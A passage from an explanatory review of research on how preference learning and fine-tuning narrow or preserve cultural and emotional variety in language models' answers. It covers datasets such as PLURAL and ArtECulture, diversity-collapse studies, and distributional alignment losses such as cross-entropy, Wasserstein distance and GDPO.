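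Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment with candidate replies of this second kind, and raters explained 44% of their choices in writing. Of the two newer datasets, Community Alignment is better for studying disagreement because many people judged the same replies. But it covers only five countries, and it records which replies people like, so it can't show how their emotions differ.

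### Whether reward models recognise a fitting reply

Even with good data, a reward model has to detect what makes a reply suit one culture but not another. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for ten cultures, each with its own language. For each of 8,576 prompts, the reward model had to pick the culturally appropriate reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored highest at 76.5%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 75.9%. The prompts covered everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms, and the hardest were those on values, the area closest to emotional norms.

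The researchers also edited replies to see what affected the scores. Changing the cultural content should change a reply's score considerably, while translating the reply, rewording it or deleting the name of the culture should matter little. The best reward models behaved this way, and weaker ones did the reverse. A language model trained with a weaker one could score higher by naming a culture than by showing an understanding of it. That might encourage answers like the one in which Llama 3.2 traced a Chinese persona's shame to Confucian values, although nobody has shown that it did.

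These tests are useful to developers, since reward models that scored higher also produced language models that did better on other cultural tests. But the benchmark has only one right reply per prompt, and the researchers created the wrong replies mostly by giving models information about the wrong culture, so it measures how well a reward model tells cultures apart. A reward model with a perfect score would be like the model in the example above that knows the country, and it could still ignore the minority in each country.

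### Raters under strain

A rater's choice may also depend on how the rater feels that day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long hours may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If so, reply A would gain votes for reasons unrelated to the user or anyone's culture.

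Their calculation shows how training could amplify a small shift in preferences. If strain affects a fifth of all judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply in those cases, the pooled preference for that reply rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% would increase the reward gap from 0 to about 0.12. With β = 0.1 and equal reference odds, the trained model would then give the validating reply about 77% of the time instead of 50%.

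Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, because they would err in the same direction. Shared conditions also make the evidence weaker than it would be from the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the judgements within a group correlate at only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little about people who compare chatbot replies. The most direct test would check whether raters' choices drift as they see more distressing material, but this requires records that companies don't publish.

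### Models before and after alignment

If preference learning works as the formula implies, it should make models' answers less varied. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five pairs of small models. In most pairs, one model had only instruction training and the other also had preference learning. They asked each model to play many different people and say which colour it associated with a word, or which of two animals or politicians was more like a third.

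Their measure for colours separates real differences between people from inconsistency. Each simulated person answered twice, and the score is high when answers differ more between people than between one person's two attempts. Human participants scored 15.8, and every model scored lower. Preference learning lowered the score by about 0.5 on average. This effect is statistically clear but small next to the human score, and it rests on only three complete pairs because two models gave too many invalid answers. For the two Gemma models, the score rose instead in some of the tests at different temperatures. Giving the models detailed personas did little to close the gap with people.

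Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that much of the loss comes earlier, during SFT. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, they followed versions of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish its data and intermediate stages, through each stage of training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety during SFT and only another 4% during DPO. The version trained to answer directly had lost 38% by the end of SFT and lost another 23% during DPO. On prompts from PRISM, where people raised questions about values, the reasoning version lost 78% overall.

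Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. The reasoning version learned from the answers of two other models, so it had few perspectives to imitate. The comparison is imperfect because the direct version's SFT started from the reasoning version's and recovered some variety. Even so, it shows that SFT can narrow a model's answers before training on preference comparisons begins.

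Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, go further and argue that the convergence begins in pretraining. They too found very similar answers after SFT in Olmo 3 and another family of models, with only modest changes afterwards. To find the source, they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples that taught it the form of a metaphor but covered none of the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. When they added a single example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison and called time a river in 48% of its answers.

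The experiment is good evidence that SFT can bring out preferences a model already has. It doesn't rule out that SFT can also create new ones, because the model did learn the sandwich when the example appeared five to seven times. Commercial training sets contain millions of examples and may repeat an attitude far more often than that. Fortier and colleagues' finding also fits the formula, in which any leaning of the reference model carries over into the trained one. If a model already treats anger as the natural reaction to a family row, a slight majority of raters is enough to make it give that answer almost every time.

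Some comparisons of pretrained and finished models suggest that alignment has a far larger effect. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers from the pretrained Qwen3-14B to the same question fell into 9.3 distinct groups on average, and ten from the finished model into 3.6. The paper concludes that alignment causes the uniformity. But it grouped answers by shared word pairs, so two answers with the same meaning in different words could count as distinct. Pretrained models also tend to wander off the subject, which adds unwanted variety. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the pretrained Llama 3 8B was about three times as varied as the aligned version, but the aligned version scored about six times as high for quality.

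Whether alignment appears to reduce or increase variety can depend on how variety is defined. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reviews studies with seemingly contradictory results. In one, preference-tuned models wrote a wider range of programs than other models when the researchers counted only programs that worked. In another, alignment made separate answers more alike but increased the number of viewpoints in each. The second result matters for emotion because a model that tells every user "you may feel angry, guilty or relieved" acknowledges more of the ways people react than a model that picks one feeling at random, even though its answer is the same every time.

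Most of these studies also tested something other than pooled human preferences. In four of Murthy and colleagues' five pairs, AI systems supplied the preferences. The Olmo 3 models relied heavily on preference pairs produced by AI, and their final stage of training used reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The results show that training after pretraining narrows the range of models' responses, but they provide little evidence about how much of this narrowing comes from the majority in a mixed pool outvoting everyone else.

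In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment makes models worse at predicting people. They measured how much probability models gave to the answers of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Pretrained models predicted the answers better than their aligned versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small by the usual standards of psychology but grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

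Exaggerating the majority can't fully explain why the aligned models predicted people's answers less well, because their top answers also matched people's less often. If the models had only become more certain, their top answers would have matched as often as before. Training for correct reasoning may have led them to give right answers where people make ordinary errors. Adding information about each participant, including nationality where available, hardly improved the predictions. Binz and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on human answers improved predictions in new experiments, so further training can restore some of what alignment removes.

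The little evidence on emotion is mixed. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) used a program to label the emotion in each sentence of stories written by Olmo models at successive stages of training. Stories from later stages had more neutral narration and less of almost every emotion, with the largest drops in surprise, curiosity, anger and disgust. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), by contrast, found that training after pretraining increased expressions of distress in Google's Gemma. Alignment therefore doesn't reduce every emotion in every model, and neither paper examined whether it makes people from different countries sound more alike.

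## What fine-tuning on one country's data gains and loses

If pooled preferences favour the majority across countries, a developer can instead train a model on one country's data. In the earlier two-country example, knowing the country corrected the typical answer but almost eliminated the answer that 30% of people in country Y preferred. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how closely real fine-tuning follows this pattern. Most concern values or manners, because many countries have large surveys of values, while comparable data on emotions are scarce.

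### From survey answers to training examples

Preference learning needs a user's message and two replies, but a survey answer such as "family is very important" contains neither. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the missing text. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries. It keeps 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, the ones about how people ought to behave or what they should pursue, and drops those about facts and personal habits.

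They then selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match that country's mix of sex, age and education. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model received the person's background and answers and wrote five scenarios, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. In one, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against it, because that fits the respondent's survey answers. A further step expanded the replies to the length and tone of a chatbot's advice. The paper reports about 500,000 comparisons, although 2,000 respondents, with 41 groups of questions each and five scenarios per group, would give 410,000.

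The respondents never saw these replies, so their preferences are inferred from what they told an interviewer. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. They also noticed odd details, such as Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

The generated data preserve much of the difference between countries. A simple statistical model correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from in 89% of cases using the survey answers and 78% using the generated replies, compared with 20% for guessing. The pattern of differences among people in each country also stayed similar. But the researchers divided all the differences by their overall average before comparing them, so this check would not detect a loss that shrank every difference by the same proportion.

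### What training on PLURAL changed

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. For each country, they kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. They set β, which controls the penalty for moving away from the original model, to 0.1, as in the earlier example.

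They tested the results against GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers that rated 62 societies on nine scales, such as assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, for instance whether bonuses should be equal or depend on merit, and another model scored its answers from 1 to 7. The error is the gap between the model's average score and the country's, averaged over the nine scales.

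Training reduced this error for all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Just telling the original model where the user was from reduced it by 6.3% at most, which wasn't statistically significant. Training on about 5,000 Indian comparisons reduced the error by 18.1% when the comparisons were based on survey respondents, but by only 7.0% when they were based on invented Indian personas. Two Qwen models trained on the Brazilian data improved less, by 6% to 7%.

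The Indian model's error against India's profile fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points, which is still nearly twice the average difference between any two of the five countries' profiles (0.49 points). Part of the remaining error may come from the comparison, since managers filled in a questionnaire about their society while the models gave advice on dilemmas.

The five trained models also differed from one another by only 0.089 points on average, about 18% of the distance between the real countries. Training created this variation, since all five started as the same model and answered the same prompts. Agarwal and colleagues instead describe it as variation that the models "preserve" after training has compressed the rest. When the researchers used SFT on the preferred replies instead of DPO, the distance between the models was 23% of the real one after one pass through the data and 30% after two,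 so too little training may explain part of the shortfall.

The same numbers suggest that much of what the Indian model learned wasn't specific to India. Its profile had to shift by at least 0.36 points for its error to fall by that much, yet it ended up much less than 0.36 points from the profiles of the other countries' models. Most of those models must therefore have shifted in a similar direction. A map of the profiles in the paper suggests that each model also moved somewhat towards its own country. Scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile, and the Japanese model against India's, would show more clearly how much of the improvement was specific to each country.

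The improvement also varied by scale. Seven of the nine scales improved on average, and gender equality hardly changed, possibly because safety training makes it harder to shift a model toward less egalitarian answers. Only humane orientation got worse. This scale concerns kindness and generosity and is probably the closest of the nine to emotional life.

None of these tests measured variation within a country. The researchers compared only averages, and they used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. A model that had learned that Indians disagree about a dilemma would therefore still have given only one answer.

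### When people judge what is typical

Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare replies from the trained and original models. The 104 evaluators favoured the trained model with a probability of 0.66. The figure was 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan, but only 0.58 in Brazil, where the difference from chance wasn't significant. For this comparison, the researchers chose 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the advantage on ordinary questions is probably smaller. In a second comparison, with a model trained on Community Alignment, the overall preference of 0.57 wasn't significant.

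The evaluators judged which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, and this question can favour stereotypes. In one dilemma, someone could apply for a senior post but would have to compete with several coworkers. A Japanese evaluator who would apply without hesitation might still choose the reply that gives up the post for the sake of harmony, because it sounds more Japanese. One evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

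The evaluators also said which reply better matched their own values. Agarwal and colleagues set those answers aside because the sample was too small to estimate what a whole country values. But even a small sample could show how often the two judgements differ, which would help distinguish a model that represents people from one that represents their idea of their compatriots. A separate question is whether a model should express national tendencies at all, given the risk of stereotyping.

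### Six models that stopped varying their answers

PLURAL shows how much difference training can create between models that start out identical. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) instead studies how much training reduces the differences a model already shows when it plays different people.

The researchers used six small models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none of them close to the leading models of late 2026. They trained each model on 14 countries at once, using supervised fine-tuning on the answers of 20 people per country to 31 World Values Survey questions about subjects such as trust, religion and politics. A persona prompt gave each person's country, region, age, sex, social class, education and marital status. The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of 80 people per country who weren't in the training data.

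Fine-tuning brought every model's answers closer to people's, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how the variety of the answers changed, as a range across the six models. It also includes a second version of each model, trained without the American and Australian data.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between answers for two people from different countries (0–100) | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
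| Answers that match the most common human answer | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |
| Different answers given to a question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

Leaving out the American and Australian answers didn't prevent the loss, so the dominance of those two countries in the training data can't be the main cause.

The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models anchor on the majority. The models did converge on one answer, but it often wasn't the majority's. No model gave the most common human answer more than 58% of the time. After training on all 14 countries, Gemma gave almost the same answer to a question whatever the persona, but that answer was the most common human one in only 48% of cases.

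That answer could be far off. When asked how often they attend religious services, most fine-tuned models settled on the most common human answer, which 39% of people gave, but the version of Qwen3 trained without American and Australian data settled on one that only 6% of people gave. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time, while 54% of people chose "trust somewhat".

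Convergence can also hurt particular groups. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5's score for the Nigerian group that the models matched worst fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after fine-tuning. The paper's description of such losses as common to all the model families is true only of the versions trained without American and Australian data. With the full data, three of the six models improved for this group.

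### Why one answer scores best

Researchers usually measure how well a model matches people in a way that lets the model raise its score by varying its answers less. Suppose 50% of a group choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. The researchers compare each of the model's answers with one person's answer from the group.

If 50% of a group answers A, 30% answers B and 20% answers C, a model that always answers A is right 50% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the group does is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). No mixture of answers can beat always answering A, because the expected score is an average of the three shares, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

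Partial credit for near misses doesn't remove the problem. For questions with an ordered scale, Zhang and colleagues use

score = 1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of options − 1)

A model scores highest on such a scale by always giving the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. In the first section's example about anger after a quarrel, half the people in country B chose one of the two extremes of a six-point scale. A model that always answered 3 would score 64% there, although only one person in ten gave that answer. A model that reproduced the country's actual spread of answers would score 56%.

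Zhang and colleagues list people's score as 100, which comes from comparing each person with themselves. Answers from two people in different countries differ by 37.9 on average, so those people would score only about 62 against each other. Two of the fine-tuned models, Llama 3 and Mistral, scored 68 and 70, so they predicted a person's answers better than a real foreigner's answers would, even though they had lost most of the variety that real people show.

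However, the measure can't explain the whole collapse. On trust in people of another nationality, more than half of respondents chose "trust somewhat", so that answer was the median and would have scored best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models moved to a cautious middle option because it is close to most people's answers, but by their formula this lowered the score. The models were also never trained on the score. If half the people in the data say A, a model trained with SFT fits the data best by giving A a probability of 50%.

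### What greedy decoding hides

Even a model that had learned those probabilities perfectly would have looked flattened in this test, because Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option. If A has a probability of 50% and the other two answers have 30% and 20%, the model answers A every time, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that gives A a probability of 99%.

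Greedy decoding also makes some of the comparisons with people unfair. The figure of 3.6 different answers per question counts every option that at least one person chose. With 80 people from each of 14 countries, someone will choose nearly every option, and the questions in the training data offered only about three and a half options on average. The models' answers, however, could vary only when a change of persona changed the most probable answer. An effective number of answers, calculated from the models' probabilities, would make a fairer comparison.

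Decoding isn't the whole explanation, because the persona changed the answers much more often before fine-tuning, with the same decoding setting. Some of that earlier variety may have been exaggerated. If age and social class barely predict a person's trust in foreigners, a model that changes its answer with each of them is stereotyping, and training on real answers should stop it. But answers to questions about religion differ greatly between countries such as Nigeria and China, and a model that gives the same answer for both has lost a real difference. Sampling the answers repeatedly, or reading the probabilities directly, would show how much stereotyping and how much real variation the model lost.

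Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions that use few independent patterns of activity, which is known as low-rank bias. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this bias limits what fine-tuning can store, so the model keeps the broad pattern of answers and loses the finer cultural distinctions. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question, before and after fine-tuning. In most models, fewer than 10% of the original neurons were still in the top 100 afterwards.

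This suggests that the fine-tuned models process the questions differently, but it doesn't show that limited capacity made their answers uniform. The researchers say that it isn't causal proof. PLURAL's results also give some reason to doubt that explanation. A second pass through the same data made its country models more different from one another, although the adapters were no larger, so the first pass hadn't used up their capacity for national differences.

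Zhang and colleagues tested only SFT, so they can't say whether preference learning would have reduced variety more than SFT did, or less. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, DPO produced smaller differences between countries than SFT did.

### Preferences from native speakers

Local training data can come from ratings of model replies as well as from survey answers. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and asked native speakers to rate replies from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10. For each question, they used the highest-rated reply as the preferred one and the lowest-rated reply as the rejected one.

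Training with DPO on these pairs helped some models far more than others. On questions about Chinese culture, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10, as scored by GPT-4o. Gemma 2 9B rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on Arab culture, while Mistral 7B stayed at 2.3 on Japanese culture. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference learning works only if a model already has some knowledge of the culture. Mistral's results fit this, but Llama made the largest gain from a fairly low starting point.

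The main ratings came from two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. Further annotators largely agreed with them, but this is less reassuring because the researchers had deliberately left out controversial topics on which personal views diverge. Leaving these out makes sense in a test of shared customs, though in a test of emotional responses it would remove many of the situations in which people in the same country react differently from one another.

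Some of CARE's reference answers describe disagreement. The reference answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, for example, is that some do and many don't. A model could learn from such examples to acknowledge several reactions in one reply.

Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) divided the Arab world more finely in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*. Their dataset, ArabPref, has 31,060 training pairs in English and Arabic and covers all 22 countries of the Arab League. They took descriptions of local behaviour from travel blogs, embassies' travel advice and a database of cultural observations, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn them into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour. Annotators native to each country checked the test questions. According to the dataset, for example, it is acceptable for couples to hold hands in public in Lebanon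 but not in Egypt.

After DPO on these pairs, Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, wrote much better replies according to GPT-4o, and its score in English rose from 3.7 to 4.5 out of 5. But it improved little on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included customs from other Arab countries, from 49.6% to 52.6% in English and from 39.4% to 40.2% in Arabic. The training evidently taught it more about giving advice that sounds culturally appropriate than about how one Arab country differs from another. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 79% in English and 76% in Arabic on the same questions.

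Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may miss diversity within each country and aspects of culture such as emotional expression. Travel advice is also unlikely to supply either, since it mostly covers what visitors should do and rarely how locals differ in their feelings about it.

### How far the results apply to emotions

Scores for matching individuals work the same way for emotions as for values. If half of a group would feel angry, 30% sad and 20% guilty, a model gets the best score by answering "anger" every time. But these studies don't show that 18% is also the share of emotional differences that DPO would create between countries, or that fine-tuning would make emotional answers as uniform as it made answers about trust.

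PLURAL's method also wouldn't transfer easily to emotions. A person who puts family before work will probably like advice that does the same, so survey answers about values help predict which reply someone would prefer. Emotions are less useful for this, because people don't always want a reply that shares their feeling. A survey of emotions could supply examples of what people feel, which suits SFT, but researchers would still have to ask which replies those people want.

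One study, *ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), trained models directly on emotional responses from several cultures, though the responses were to art. It compiled 6,792 artworks that speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic had labelled with the emotion they felt. Each viewer chose from nine options, including contentment, awe, sadness and "other", and wrote a short explanation. About four or five viewers per language judged each artwork, and the most common emotion became that language's label.

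Without fine-tuning, the best of 16 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 49.9% of the labels right, and GPT-5.5 got 44.1%. Every model did best on the English labels. SFT on 11 open models, with prompts that named the culture, raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points, to between 66% and 69%. The table shows the percentages for Qwen3.6-27B, the most accurate model after SFT, and includes a test on the images from CEDAR, which weren't in the training data.

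| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks, original model | 57.6 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| Artworks, fine-tuned | 67.2 | 76.9 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| CEDAR images, original model | 44.5 | 13.8 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| CEDAR images, fine-tuned | 49.8 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 42.5 |

This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can teach a model which emotions are typical of a culture. The improvement on CEDAR matters most, because Dai and colleagues collected those labels separately, for everyday stories with pictures rather than for works of art.

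Part of the improvement from fine-tuning probably has simpler causes, and one may be that it repaired a weakness with Chinese prompts. The original Qwen did especially badly when prompted in Chinese. Asking it in English about Chinese viewers' emotions raised its accuracy on the artworks from 38.7% to 49.6% without any training.

The model may also have learned which emotions Chinese viewers name most often, whatever the picture. Another experiment points to this. Instead of training the model, Chen and colleagues gave it notes about the objects in a picture, such as the emotion that Chinese viewers most often associate with the moon. Accuracy on the Chinese labels rose to 63.9%. With randomly chosen notes, it still rose to 55.1%, about two-thirds of the gain. The researchers explain that any such notes push the model towards emotions that are common in the dataset. A model that relied on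 this alone would have learned one or two typical feelings per culture and little about what causes them.

Fine-tuning also made the explanations worse. Their average length fell from 30.5 to 15.1 words across the open models, and many became generic, such as one saying that the rocks and trees were very detailed. When native speakers compared explanations from the two versions of Qwen, they preferred the original's in 59% of English comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 16%. The figures were 76% and 13% in Chinese, and 68% and 26% in Arabic. Chen and colleagues think that because each picture came with several different explanations, the model learned to write short sentences that would suit many viewers. It may also have copied the brevity of viewers who were paid to label many pictures. The fine-tuned model, though more accurate, would often be less useful to someone who wants to understand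 a reaction.

The training data also left out much of the disagreement among viewers. In the older collection that supplied most of the pictures, only 43% of images had a majority emotion among English speakers and 40% among Arabic speakers. Chen and colleagues kept only pictures that had a majority emotion in each of the three languages. Even for these pictures, 24% to 30% of viewers chose an emotion other than the majority's, and the training labels left out their answers. Chen and colleagues propose that future datasets use labels that preserve this disagreement. They already have the answers needed to make such labels, because each viewer chose an emotion independently.

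## Training methods that aim at the whole range of responses

A dataset that records only the majority's emotion can't teach a model how many people feel something else. Several research groups have therefore developed training methods that treat disagreement as information to learn. These methods have different aims because a model can reasonably use disagreement in more than one way.

### Three kinds of pluralism

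*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three such aims. Suppose that after a quarrel with their parents, 50% of people in a country would feel mainly angry, 30% sad and 20% guilty.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable response in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. A user who asks how people usually feel after such a quarrel would read that many are angry, while others are sad or guilty. The model doesn't need the percentages, but someone has to decide which responses count as reasonable. Giving a very rare reaction as much space as a common one also creates a false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

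Under steerable pluralism, the model follows a specified perspective. If told to answer as someone who puts duty to parents first, it might express guilt and explain it in terms of that duty. Persona prompts are a way to request this behaviour. If the prompt names only a country, the model still has to handle disagreement within that country, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe.

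Distributional pluralism, also called distributional alignment, aims for a model that gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. If 50% of that population would answer "anger", 30% "sadness" and 20% "guilt", the model would give those answers about 50, 30 and 20 times over 100 runs. Developers have to choose the population and find out how often its members give each answer, and those figures may not exist for many open-ended questions.

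Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 studies by which of these aims each pursued and whose answers each used as the standard. Some studies appear more than once, which gives 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism. Ten of the distributional entries concern countries or regions, but none of the Overton entries do. So these studies don't show whether a model can tell which reactions people in a particular country would consider reasonable.

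In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no alignment method designed to make a model match a population's distribution of responses. They suggested training on survey answers, but didn't know how well this would generalize to questions outside the survey.

### Training on percentages

The most direct method minimises the cross-entropy between people's answers and the model's:

loss = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

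Here P(y) is the share of people who give answer y, Q(y) is the model's probability of giving it, and the sum runs over all the answers to a question. In the quarrel example, a model that matches people exactly has a loss of 1.03. A model that gives anger a probability of 90% and the other two emotions 5% each has a loss of 1.55, and one that never answers "guilt" has an infinite loss. A model scored on how often it matches individuals does best by always giving the most common answer, but cross-entropy penalises this heavily.

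Ordinary supervised fine-tuning already minimises this quantity if the data include everyone's answers, so the developer's choice of which answers to keep matters most. In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues trained on the majority emotion for each artwork, which sets P to 1 for that emotion and 0 for all the others.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) proposes a related loss for survey respondents with particular backgrounds:

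loss = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y) / P(y))

This second loss is also lowest when the model matches people exactly, but it penalizes a missing answer much less. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and the model gives 70%, 30% and 0%. The cross-entropy is infinite, but the second loss is only 0.12, because the model's probability of zero removes the missing answer from the sum. A model that can't fit the data perfectly is therefore more likely to drop a rare feeling if developers train it with the second loss.

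Neither formula takes account of the order of a rating scale. If everyone in a country rates their anger at 6, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 1 have the same infinite cross-entropy. Wasserstein distance separates them, and on an ordered scale it has a simple formula:

W = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

F(k) is the share of answers at point k or below, for people (P) and for the model (Q), and the sum runs over every point except the last. The model that always answers 5 is at a distance of 1 and the other at a distance of 5. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to find the personas a model represents worst and then fine-tunes the model on them. In one case, 37% of middle-aged American men chose 10 on a ten-point question about religion, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5.

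This measure suits ratings of how angry someone feels, but emotion names have no natural order. To use it with them, a developer would have to decide how far sadness is from guilt, for example, perhaps by comparing their valence and arousal.

### Whether the match carries over to new questions

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used political and social opinions to test the point that Sorensen and colleagues had left open. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model by current standards, with cross-entropy on 70% of 1,506 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and held back 15% for the final test. For comparison, Jo also adjusted the original model's temperature to fit people's answers as closely as possible.

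| | Average Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| Original model, one best temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Original model, best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, questions used in training | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, new questions | 0.13 |

The fine-tuned model did almost as well on new questions as on those it had trained on, so it had learned more than a list of survey results. Choosing a temperature for each question worked slightly better, but it requires knowing people's answers in advance.

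Adjusting the temperature helped more here than it did with emotions, where Bhattacharyya and colleagues found no systematic improvement in any model. One reason may be that they raised the temperature to a fixed maximum, while Jo searched for the value that fitted best. A temperature chosen this way can reduce the error even if the model has learned nothing about people's views, because a model whose most common answer is wrong gets closer to people's answers by spreading its own out. Jo doesn't report how well an even spread would have scored, so it's hard to say how much of the fine-tuned model's improvement came from learning what Americans think.

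The same doubt applies to the test across topics. Jo trained separate models on eight topics, including religion, gender and Covid-19, and tested each on the others. Almost every combination improved. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, which suggests that the models learned something about opinions. But we would also expect improvement almost everywhere if training mainly taught the models to be less certain. An equivalent test for emotions would be to train a model on family quarrels and then ask it about a different subject, such as humiliation at work.

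Open-ended answers were much harder to match. Jo also used questions from *Family Feud*, an American game show that asks 100 people things like what they read besides books. After training on a tenth of these questions, the model's answers to new ones had a total variation distance of 0.67 from people's, down from about 0.74. This distance is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. On 20% of the new questions, the model didn't produce any answer that people had given.

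Training on *Family Feud* also had side effects. The model cut off about a third of its stories and told jokes without the punchline. When asked how it was, it said it was "functioning properly", whereas the original model said it was doing well and asked about the user's day. The model trained on opinions had no such problems, but its ordinary replies didn't noticeably change. A model might therefore learn from multiple-choice questions that 20% of people feel guilty after a quarrel and still write the same reply to every user.

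Developers can also leave the model as it is and correct its answer percentages afterwards. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues did this in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) by fitting regression models to adjust a language model's answer distributions. When they applied the corrections to a survey they hadn't used for fitting, the adjusted distributions were closer to people's answers in 85.5% to 92.8% of settings, depending on the survey. Showing the language model a few examples in the prompt didn't help consistently.

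Jo's percentages describe Americans as a whole, so the experiment covers variation within one country. The same loss could also preserve differences between countries if each question named a country and came with that country's percentages.

### Preference learning with a distribution built in

Training on survey percentages teaches a model which option to pick, but a chatbot writes whole replies. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to make preference learning preserve a group's range of opinions. They first confirmed that DPO trains a model towards the majority's choices when people disagree. During training, the model increasingly favoured the replies that the majority preferred, while its preference for the minority's replies started negative and fell further.

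Their method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), has the model state a belief before it writes the reply:

p(y) = Σ p(b) p(y | b)

The model samples a belief b with probability p(b), then writes a reply y with a probability that depends on b. A calibration loss trains the first step by moving p(b) towards the group's actual percentages. A DPO loss trains the second by comparing replies with the belief fixed, so people with different beliefs no longer give conflicting preferences for the same comparison. In the quarrel example, the model would sample anger 50% of the time, sadness 30% and guilt 20%, then write what a person with that feeling might say.

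Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, both far weaker than any current chatbot. They used survey questions and answers about global issues from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, which GPT-3.5 turned into short dialogues. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the opinions in Pythia's output and each country's answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

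| | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The order was the same for GPT-2 in every country. Most of the improvement came from the calibration loss, since training on it alone brought the beliefs much closer to the target and training on the preference part alone did not. So GDPO is best understood as the survey method described above with a less damaging form of preference learning added.

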